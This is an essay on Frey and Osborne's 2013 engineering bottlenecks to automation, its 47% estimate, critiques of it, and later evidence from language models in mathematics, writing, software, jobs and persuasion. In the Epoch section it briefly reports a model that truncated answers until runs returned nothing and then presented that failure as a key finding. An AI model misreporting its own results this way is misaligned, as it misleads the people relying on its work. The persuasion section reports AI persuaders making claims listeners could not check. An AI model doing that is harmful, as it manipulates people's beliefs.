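# Frey and Osborne's engineering bottlenecks as predicted limits to automation

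## What the 2013 paper predicted and how it reached its numbers

In the study of automation, an engineering bottleneck is a kind of task that machines do poorly and that therefore limits which jobs they can take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning professor Michael A. Osborne (now listed by Exeter College, Oxford, as Maike Osborne) named three bottlenecks, which they expected to hold "over the next decade or two". Perception and manipulation means recognising and handling irregular objects in unstructured places. Creative intelligence means producing ideas or artefacts that are both new and valuable, and social intelligence covers negotiating, persuading, reading people and caring for them. The paper is best known for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", its term for automating jobs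 with computer-controlled equipment, including robots. That figure is roughly the share of workers whose jobs involve too little of these three kinds of task to protect them.

### From routine tasks to bottlenecks

Until then, economists had mostly worked with a narrower idea of what computers do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in manual or mental tasks that follow explicit rules, and complement workers in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Consistent with this, they found that where computers spread, people did less routine manual and mental work and more nonroutine mental work. Their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Their examples of nonroutine work included driving in city traffic and reading scrawled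 handwriting on a cheque, which most adults do easily but nobody could write down as rules.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne cited those two examples as out of date. Google had announced self-driving cars in 2010, and software could read handwriting. In both cases, learning algorithms had used large numbers of recorded examples to find patterns that no programmer could have written out as rules. Frey and Osborne concluded that, except where the bottlenecks applied, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task" for which someone could gather enough data.

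They put this into a small model of production, adapted from the 2003 one:

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, S is labour in tasks that computers can take over, C is computer capital, N is labour in tasks that computers cannot take over, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of N. Because S and C are added together, a unit of one can replace a unit of the other, and employers buy C in place of S as computing gets cheaper. Because N multiplies that sum, cheaper computing also makes N more valuable, and workers move into it. The 2003 model put routine work in S and nonroutine work in N. Frey and Osborne narrowed N to labour in perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. How far automation could go in the twenty-first century would then depend on how fast engineers overcame these three bottlenecks.

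### Nine numbers for each occupation

To turn the bottlenecks into estimates, Frey and Osborne needed to know how much of each one a job involves. They used nine of the many variables in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation requires, which draws on surveys of workers and occupational experts.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Precise finger movements to grasp or assemble very small objects |
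| | Manual dexterity | Quick movements of hands and arms to grasp, move or assemble objects |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | How often the job involves them |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Coming up with unusual or clever ideas, or creative solutions |
| | Fine arts | Knowledge of the theory and technique of music, dance, visual art, drama and sculpture |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Noticing how others react and understanding why |
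| | Negotiation | Bringing people together and reconciling their differences |
| | Persuasion | Getting others to change their minds or behaviour |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal, medical or emotional care |

O\*NET rates most of the nine variables twice, once for importance and once for level. Frey and Osborne used the level because its concrete examples give some idea of how capable a machine would have to be. For manual dexterity, a low level corresponds to screwing a light bulb into a socket, a medium level to packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible, and a high level to open-heart surgery. O\*NET rates cramped work space by frequency instead. None of the nine variables measures how well a worker has to see or recognise things, and cramped work space is the closest to a measure of perception.

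Frey and Osborne merged some occupations and dropped those without data, which left 702, each described by nine numbers. These occupations covered 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment in 2010.

### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The numbers alone were not enough to determine which jobs a machine could do, so Frey and Osborne also relied on human judgement. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. For each one, they asked whether its tasks could be specified well enough, given big data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought all of its tasks could be automated, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest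 about. Dishwashers, cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, clergy, fashion designers, plumbers and waiters got a 0.

A statistical model then learned the connection between the nine numbers and the labels. The one they settled on, a Gaussian process classifier, starts from the assumption that jobs with similar profiles should get similar scores. It gives every job a hidden value, f, and fits a smooth surface that runs high near jobs labelled 1 and low near jobs labelled 0. The surface can bend, so a variable may matter only when another one is large, which a plain weighted sum of the nine cannot express. The logistic function converts f into a probability:

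P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of about 0.85 gives 0.7, and an f of 2.75 gives 0.94. If a job is very different from all 70 labelled jobs, the model leaves its f near zero. A probability near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the job is a borderline case or that it resembles none of the labelled jobs.

The resulting probabilities of computerisation run from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers. Frey and Osborne called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk, and added up the people employed in each band. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. The 47% figure therefore includes every worker in an occupation above 0.7 and none in an occupation just below it.

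Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly drawn one labelled 0. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Theirs averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for a linear model. The classifier therefore matched the labels well, but the labels were Frey and Osborne's own opinions. Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics complains in a set of slides (*Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*) that the algorithm predicts hand-made ratings and that the study has no external validation. If everybody at the workshop had shared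 the same mistaken idea about driving, for example, and applied it consistently, the AUC could have been just as high. Frey and Osborne concede that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once somebody has computerised it.

For this reason Frey and Osborne treated their labels as noisy measurements that the model could correct. For six of the 70 occupations, the model's score fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. Waiters and waitresses, labelled 0, scored 0.94 because they resembled jobs that the experts had labelled 1 on the nine variables. Surveyors, labelled 1, scored 0.38. The headline figure of 47% used the corrected scores, so it includes all waiters, even though the experts had judged that machines could not do a waiter's whole job.

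Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, later defended the waiters' score as a case where the algorithm's prediction was better than the experts'. They cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters that they say opened in 2016. This is weak support, because one chain shows only that some customers will eat without table service, not that a machine can do what waiters do in the restaurants that employ them. For many occupations, it would also be easy to find a reason after the fact why the algorithm was right to differ from the experts.

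### Tasks, occupations and lost jobs

Readers have taken at least three different claims from the paper, and evidence for or against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The bottlenecks are kinds of task that Frey and Osborne expected machines to do poorly, and that prediction can be tested by looking at what machines can do. Their probabilities are for whole occupations, which is a stricter claim because a single task that machines can't do is enough to keep an occupation from full automation. A machine that drafts contracts automates part of a lawyer's work and may leave lawyers busier than before. Frey and Osborne said their probabilities do not capture cases in which automating some tasks frees people for others. Such cases are common. In the 2003 study, changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name accounted for almost half of computers' estimated effect on the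 demand for educated workers.

Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many jobs would disappear: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." That number depends on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, all of which they left out. Total employment also depends on the new work that cheaper production creates. A fall in the number of translators or a rise in the number of nurses would therefore not by itself show whether machines could do the work. Handel finds it unclear whether Frey and Osborne meant mass unemployment or a mass movement of workers between jobs. Their model implies movement, but their introduction opens with Keynes on technological unemployment.

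"The Future of Employment" is even less consistent about timing. In the main text, Frey and Osborne write that occupations involving the bottlenecks are unlikely to be automated "over the next decade or two", and that engineers are unlikely to fully solve the problems of perception and manipulation in that period. They describe high-risk occupations as automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and in one passage they invite readers to treat the probability scale as a rough timeline. But in the limitations section they say that they avoid predicting how many years it may take to overcome the bottlenecks. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation.

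The method supports this later reading. The labelling question concerned equipment that was state of the art in 2013, and the classifier uses no dates, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of automation by 2033. But Frey and Osborne's written statements about the bottlenecks do give a period, and can fairly be read as a forecast whose window runs from 2023 to 2033. They stood by the substance of that forecast when the window opened. In the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, published for the paper's tenth anniversary, Frey said that without major breakthroughs they expected the bottlenecks to go on constraining automation "for the foreseeable future". That proviso makes it hard to refute the forecast by pointing to a major breakthrough.

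### Two early criticisms

The best-known objection is that the 2013 paper scored whole occupations, although people with the same job title do different tasks. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) scored individual workers instead. They used an international survey in which adults reported what they do at work, estimated how the 2013 scores varied with those tasks and with other traits of the worker and the firm, and gave each worker a new score based on those estimates. Only 9% of US workers scored 0.7 or above, compared with 47% in the 2013 paper. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

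Two occupations show where they thought the 2013 paper had gone wrong. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks have a 2013 score of 0.98, yet only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople have a score of 0.92, and only 4% of them work without either. How much this proves depends on whether all interaction with people is hard to automate or only the kind that takes skill. Frey and Osborne had already taken the second view, writing that cashiers and telemarketers do interactive work that does not necessarily require much social intelligence.

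Osborne and Frey replied that jobs within an occupation probably differ little, since a cashier's work, for example, is much the same everywhere. They added that employers simplify work to suit a new machine anyway. Farm labourers in 1900 also did varied work, and nearly all of them in rich countries still ended up with tractors. Osborne and Frey's sharper objection was that Arntz and her co-authors had included sex, education and income in the estimate, so that a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi counts as safer from self-driving cars than a man without one, for no clear reason.

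Coelli and Borland (2019), economists at the University of Melbourne who were also critical of the 47%, doubted the 9% for another reason. In *Behind the headline number*, they argued that the gap between the two figures seems not to come from differences between workers in the same occupation. The survey sorts people into only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurs the differences between the detailed occupations inside each group. This pushes predicted scores towards the middle, where few of them exceed 0.7. If they are right, the low figure is due in good part to coarse data. It is also not an independent estimate, because Arntz and colleagues started from the 2013 scores and so carried over any errors in the labels.

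Coelli and Borland thought much was wrong with the labels. The workshop had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for that occupation, among them interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to a firm's operations. By Frey and Osborne's own rule, a single task that a machine could not do should have made the label a 0. The labelling question also assumed that big data was available, but someone has to collect that data, and often it is the person whose job is being labelled. Of the 13 nonroutine mental occupations labelled automatable, 12 rate average or higher on "getting information".

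Coelli and Borland also found that one of the three bottlenecks, perception and manipulation, hardly acts as a bottleneck in the model. Among the 70 labelled occupations, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space have no clear relation to the label. Across nearly all of the 702 occupations, jobs that demand more of them get *higher* probabilities of computerisation. The 2013 paper's own averages show the same pattern, with manual dexterity rising from 22 in low-risk occupations to 36 in high-risk ones, while originality falls from 51 to 32. A true bottleneck should also be able to block automation by itself, however low the job rates on everything else, and Coelli and Borland doubted that the classifier was flexible enough to represent this. They attributed the problem mainly to the labels. Whatever the cause, the low probabilities are due far more to creative and social intelligence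 than to manual skill, so the 47% figure is a poor guide to what Frey and Osborne believed about physical work.

The method gives no reason to set the cut-off for high risk at 0.7 rather than 0.5 or 0.9. High-risk occupations account for 64.2% of employment with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31.2% with a cut-off of 0.9.

Osborne and Frey had defended their work the year before this critique. They noted that the rival studies had no other data on what machines can do, and argued that the only reasonable test was therefore which model best predicted labels hidden from it. By that test, their nonlinear model beat a linear one in a later OECD study. This is a sound way to rank models, but it doesn't answer someone who distrusts the labels, and the objection about accountants applies whichever model is used. The three bottlenecks are less vulnerable than the headline number because they rest on an argument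 about engineering that doesn't depend on the 702 scores.

### How large language models are trained

Much of the later evidence on that argument comes from large language models, which work differently from the systems the workshop considered. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, broken into words and fragments of words, by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. To predict well across novels, court judgments, computer code and arguments on internet forums, the network has to learn a good deal about how people write, argue and reason. After this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train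 it further on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is adjusted towards answers that the second model rates highly. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check can replace the raters by testing whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had assumed that computers do best where the criteria for success can be stated and measured. Training on ratings loosens that condition, because raters need only recognise a better answer, not explain what makes it better.

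## Creative intelligence: originality and the arts

Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation because nobody could tell a computer what makes an idea good. They followed Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, in defining creativity as novelty combined with value. Machines could already produce novelty by combining familiar things in unfamiliar ways. Frey and Osborne cited AARON, a program whose line drawings had hung in galleries around the world, and David Cope's EMI, which composed music reminiscent of particular composers. They wrote that "generating novelty is not particularly difficult" in many such applications.

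### Values that nobody could write down

Frey and Osborne thought the hard part of automating creativity was judging value. A program that generates endless combinations needs some way to pick the few that "make sense", and they thought programmers could supply one only by stating our creative values clearly enough to encode them. They added that these values change over time and vary across cultures. Even if someone encoded a set of values, people would still disagree about whether the computer was being creative.

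Developers of large language models never stated any creative values. The models' training text reflects an enormous number of human judgements about what was worth writing, publishing and quoting. Training on ratings adds more judgements, which the raters never have to explain. Frey and Osborne came close to describing this in 2013. They wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way to benchmark the joke's subtlety, and ten years later they wrote, "We now have both."

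Ratings don't settle disagreements about value, though. Suppose 60% of raters prefer rhymed verse and 40% prefer free verse. Unless the user asks for something else, a model optimized for the highest predicted rating will write rhymed verse nearly always, not 60% of the time, so its output will hardly reflect the minority's taste. Work that some people love and others hate will also tend to score lower than work that everybody finds fairly good, which puts the kind of art that most people disliked when it was new at a disadvantage. But this matters less for jobs than for art. A publisher needs a cover that its buyers like, and it can choose among twenty candidates without any agreement about what makes a good cover.

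### Low scores for creative jobs

The 2013 ranking gives writers and authors a 0.038 probability of computerisation, application software developers 0.042, mathematicians 0.047 and graphic designers 0.082. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores of science and engineering jobs largely to the creative intelligence they require. They expected computers to complement these workers but accepted that machines might replace them in the long run.

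Frey and Osborne gave software work a low automation score of 0.042, yet they also wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable." They expected algorithms to learn from big databases of code how to write programs to a human's specification, and eventually to improve on human programmers as optimising compilers had. They argued that an algorithm could keep a whole program in working memory and find solutions that might never occur to a person. This was a good description of where the field was going. The score doesn't reflect it because the classifier used only nine ratings of what the job demands, and none of them measures how much recorded work exists for a machine to learn from.

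### The 2023 reappraisal

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, after OpenAI released GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. They asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. They conceded that AI could now handle many online social interactions, as well as creative tasks that centre on recombining existing ideas, but otherwise they expected the bottlenecks to hold.

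Much of Frey and Osborne's confidence came from the premise that the upper limit of language models "may not be too far from current models". They argued that developers had already used so much of the internet that training sets could hardly grow by further orders of magnitude, and that AI-written text was likely to make the web a worse source. Many people also expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to stop holding by about 2025. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and there was no proven business model to pay for bigger successors. Training on human ratings took a lot of labour, and Frey and Osborne read some early results as a sign that it had "hit a wall".

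Three years later it is clear that the premise was wrong. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. By mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and in 2026 models began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One weakness in the reasoning was the assumption that human text and human ratings were the main things a model could learn from. Where a computer can check answers, a model can also learn from its own attempts, and developers can generate as many of those as they can pay for. Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they allowed that false statements by AI might be fixable if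 there are "clear benchmarks of truth", but they thought such benchmarks were rare.

Their case on creativity also rests on the claim that generative AI remixes what it has learned and makes no conceptual leaps. A blend of Mozart and Schubert, they wrote, will not produce the music of Arvo Pärt, and AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. Their main example was Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that he bought from a plumbing supplier and presented as art. Duchamp did not arrive at the idea by analysing a dataset of impressionist paintings, and Frey and Osborne asked what prompt he could have given a machine to produce it. AI does best when people know what they want to optimise, such as the score in a video game, but someone who wants a breakthrough cannot define it beforehand. *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey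 and Osborne, 2023), a shorter version published that October, states that much of human creativity lies in working out what the true goal is.

Frey and Osborne also argued that language models compete with average talent. A model needs so much text that its developers must train it on large parts of the internet, because expert work is too scarce, and "average input yields average output".

There is no general reason why training on everything should produce the average of everything, because a model that predicts text well must also predict the text of excellent writers, and it can write like them when the context calls for it. The line between recombination and a leap is also blurry. One could describe *Fountain* as an unfamiliar combination of two familiar things, a urinal and an art exhibition, and it is easy to call an idea a leap after it has changed a field. The argument about goals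 is stronger than these because it predicts that AI should do well where someone can say what success is, and badly where most of the work is finding that out.

### Mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence of success. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved, or made progress on, 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. For 42% of the 372 problems, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more within a day.

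The model produced these results with little help. Almost all of them came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

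Some of this might have been brute search, since a computer can refute a general claim with little insight by trying cases until it finds an exception. But by Leech and colleagues' count, counterexamples resolved only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's release. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

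The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he described how OpenAI's solutions used this trick on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". This is recombination in Frey and Osborne's sense, since Sauer had already published the technique. Yet he called the solutions "deeply creative", and added that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If recombination can produce work like this, we can infer little about the limits of what AI can create from the fact that it recombines.

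Mathematics is a special case, as Frey and Osborne could point out, because a proof is right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and the person who posed the problem has already decided what counts as success. This probably explains a good part of why models became so strong at mathematics so early, but it doesn't make their proofs less original. A checker can reject a bad proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives no hint of which ideas would lead to a good one, and generations of mathematicians with the same criterion of success failed to find one. The claim that AI competes only with average talent is false in mathematics.

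The argument about goals still holds in a narrower form, because people chose the roughly 4,000 problems. Frey and Osborne quoted "developing new principles" from O\*NET's list of tasks for mathematicians, and this task includes deciding which questions are worth asking. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao argued that if AI takes over much of research, mathematicians can no longer concentrate only on solving as many problems as possible. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* summarises the talk as saying that somebody must also check proofs, explain them clearly and understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) similarly expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find all sorts of uses for them, though he notes that AI models could be given that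 job too. We have less evidence about these tasks, and none of them is obviously safe from automation.

### Research ideas and prose

Outside mathematics, the value of creative work usually depends on what people think of it. Experiments have compared AI with humans directly. In 2023, Frey and Osborne cited one, a crowdsourcing contest in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than the human entrants'.

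A larger experiment soon found the reverse on novelty. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write a project idea, while a language model wrote ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know which were which gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. But when Si and colleagues had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

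In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested the AI and human research ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the result. Once reviewers could see how the ideas had turned out, their scores for the AI ideas fell much further than their scores for the human ones, on novelty as well as overall quality, and the AI's lead disappeared. This weakness fits how the models are trained, because they learn from ratings what people like at first sight, and a research idea can look excellent until someone tries it. The model in both experiments dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

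Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models to write short passages in the style of award-winning authors. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, strongly for faithfulness to the style and more modestly for the quality of the writing.

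This result undercuts the argument about average talent. In 2023 Frey and Osborne wrote that AI would need to learn from small, curated sets of expert work, and that nobody could say when such an innovation would come. A few books by one author make a very small set, although the model had already been trained on a large part of the internet. The experiment does not affect their other argument, because the goal was to imitate an existing style. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a model could invent a style that readers would later value, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one within a few months.

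### Software and open-ended professional work

Most creative jobs involve working for a client or an editor with a rough idea of what would be good, rather than solving famous conjectures or inventing art forms. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on this kind of work. It gave them 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

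*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

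The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

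Epoch's results are the best support for Frey and Osborne in this area. Its house style is a small example of a creative value that nobody has fully written down, and the models did not learn it from general training on other people's preferences. However, the results cover only 11 tasks at one organisation, and the staff who judged the models were judging possible replacements for themselves. The range of tasks that models can do is also growing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

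Software is closer to mathematics, because a programmer can test code by running it. In an early experiment that Frey and Osborne cited in 2023, developers with GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 56% faster than those without it, and the less experienced gained most. Frey and Osborne concluded that Copilot would not replace coders. Their 2013 remark about software engineers now looks like the better forecast of the technology. But deciding what a program should do, and judging whether it meets the customer's needs, is open-ended work of the kind that Epoch's models did badly.

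### Jobs and pay

In 2023 Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to put pressure on established creators' pay, but not to destroy many creative jobs. They compared it to Uber. Satellite navigation had made it worthless to know every street in a city, many new drivers entered the market, and existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. Frey and Osborne thought AI would similarly let average writers and designers undercut more skilled ones. They expected novices to gain, but they did not expect demand to grow enough to offset the pressure on pay, because people have limited time to read and watch things.

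Early data on freelancers fit the prediction about pay. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed workers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers in less affected ones. Those who did design and image work suffered similar losses after the release of image generators. Freelancers with strong records were not protected, and the top ones may even have lost more than the rest. This would be expected if AI erodes the premium on skill, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best have little to fear from a machine of average talent. The study covers only the first months after these tools appeared, on one platform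 where clients can switch freelancers quickly, so it is weak evidence about salaried staff.

Among software developers, novices have done worst. Using payroll records covering millions of US workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers had held up or grown. Other causes probably contributed, since technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. But if AI is responsible for much of the fall, Frey and Osborne had the direction wrong for this occupation. Tools that help beginners do adequate work also let experienced developers get that work done without hiring beginners.

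## Social intelligence: persuasion, negotiation, perceptiveness and care

In the introduction to their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne predicted that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion. Software still had trouble recognising natural emotion in real time, and even more trouble responding to it intelligently. Computers also did badly in typed conversation, with no faces or voices to read. The evidence was the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, in which a judge typed to a program and a person at the same time and had to tell them apart. No sophisticated program had yet convinced the judges that it was human.

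Frey and Osborne attributed computers' difficulty with social tasks largely to a lack of common sense. People know a great deal about social life that is hard to put into words, and Frey and Osborne thought someone would have to give computers this knowledge. The only remedy they discussed was whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running it as software, which they did not expect to work within a decade or two.

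### Common sense and reading people

Hardly anyone writes down the rule that a guest shouldn't ask what the host's furniture cost, but novels, advice columns and forum arguments contain many scenes in which someone breaks a rule like this and someone else takes offence. Learning the pattern helps a language model predict these scenes, so it can pick up the rule without anyone stating it. Frey and Osborne knew that self-driving cars had learned from examples in a similar way, but they didn't foresee that ordinary writing could serve as a record of social life.

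Language models have since passed the test that the Loebner contestants failed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a program, then say which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model used as a baseline, only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turns users' statements into questions.

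Frey and Osborne had already questioned the Turing test in 2023. They recalled Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had fooled some judges by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor language skills, and concluded that this exposed flaws in the test rather than progress in AI. Some of this criticism also applies to GPT-4.5, because it used a persona and the judges had only five minutes. But models can also pass when a disguise should be harder to keep up. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, whose organisers had expected the language and culture to give the model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

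Speech is harder for AI to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges listening to English dialogues took real speakers for human 87% of the time and GPT-4o 26%, and no synthetic voice exceeded 38%. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. Still, if Frey and Osborne's 2013 point about real-time emotion was right, one would expect a weakness in live speech.

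Social perceptiveness involves both noticing people's reactions and understanding them, so a model can sound human without being perceptive. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, which describe a situation and ask, for example, what somebody in it feels or what the best response would be. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. This is good evidence that models can understand why people react as they do, but little evidence that they can notice reactions, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed what matters and put it into words. A nurse has to notice that a patient has gone quiet without being given such a description.

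### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the toughest comparison so far between human and machine persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a debater or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further still. Across this experiment and a second one, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. The models in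 the project ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

However, the debaters could communicate with the strangers they were persuading only by typing. They took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI match the debaters' length and speed in the second experiment, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

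The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more information, not by reading people better. The slowed-down AI still drew with some of the best debaters in the world, which counts against taking this as a defence of the bottleneck. Human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, shared values or listening also did no better than those who relied on facts. Changing a stranger's mind about a policy may take less social intelligence than the 2013 paper assumed.

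Facts might matter less when the aim is to get people to act, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 against professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over many years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI more empathetic than the canvassers.

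When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on donations.

The participants had also agreed to have these conversations, which real persuaders can't count on. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power found in experiments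 has not shown up in the real world. Much of a canvasser's or salesperson's work is getting someone to stop and listen, which experiments with willing participants leave out.

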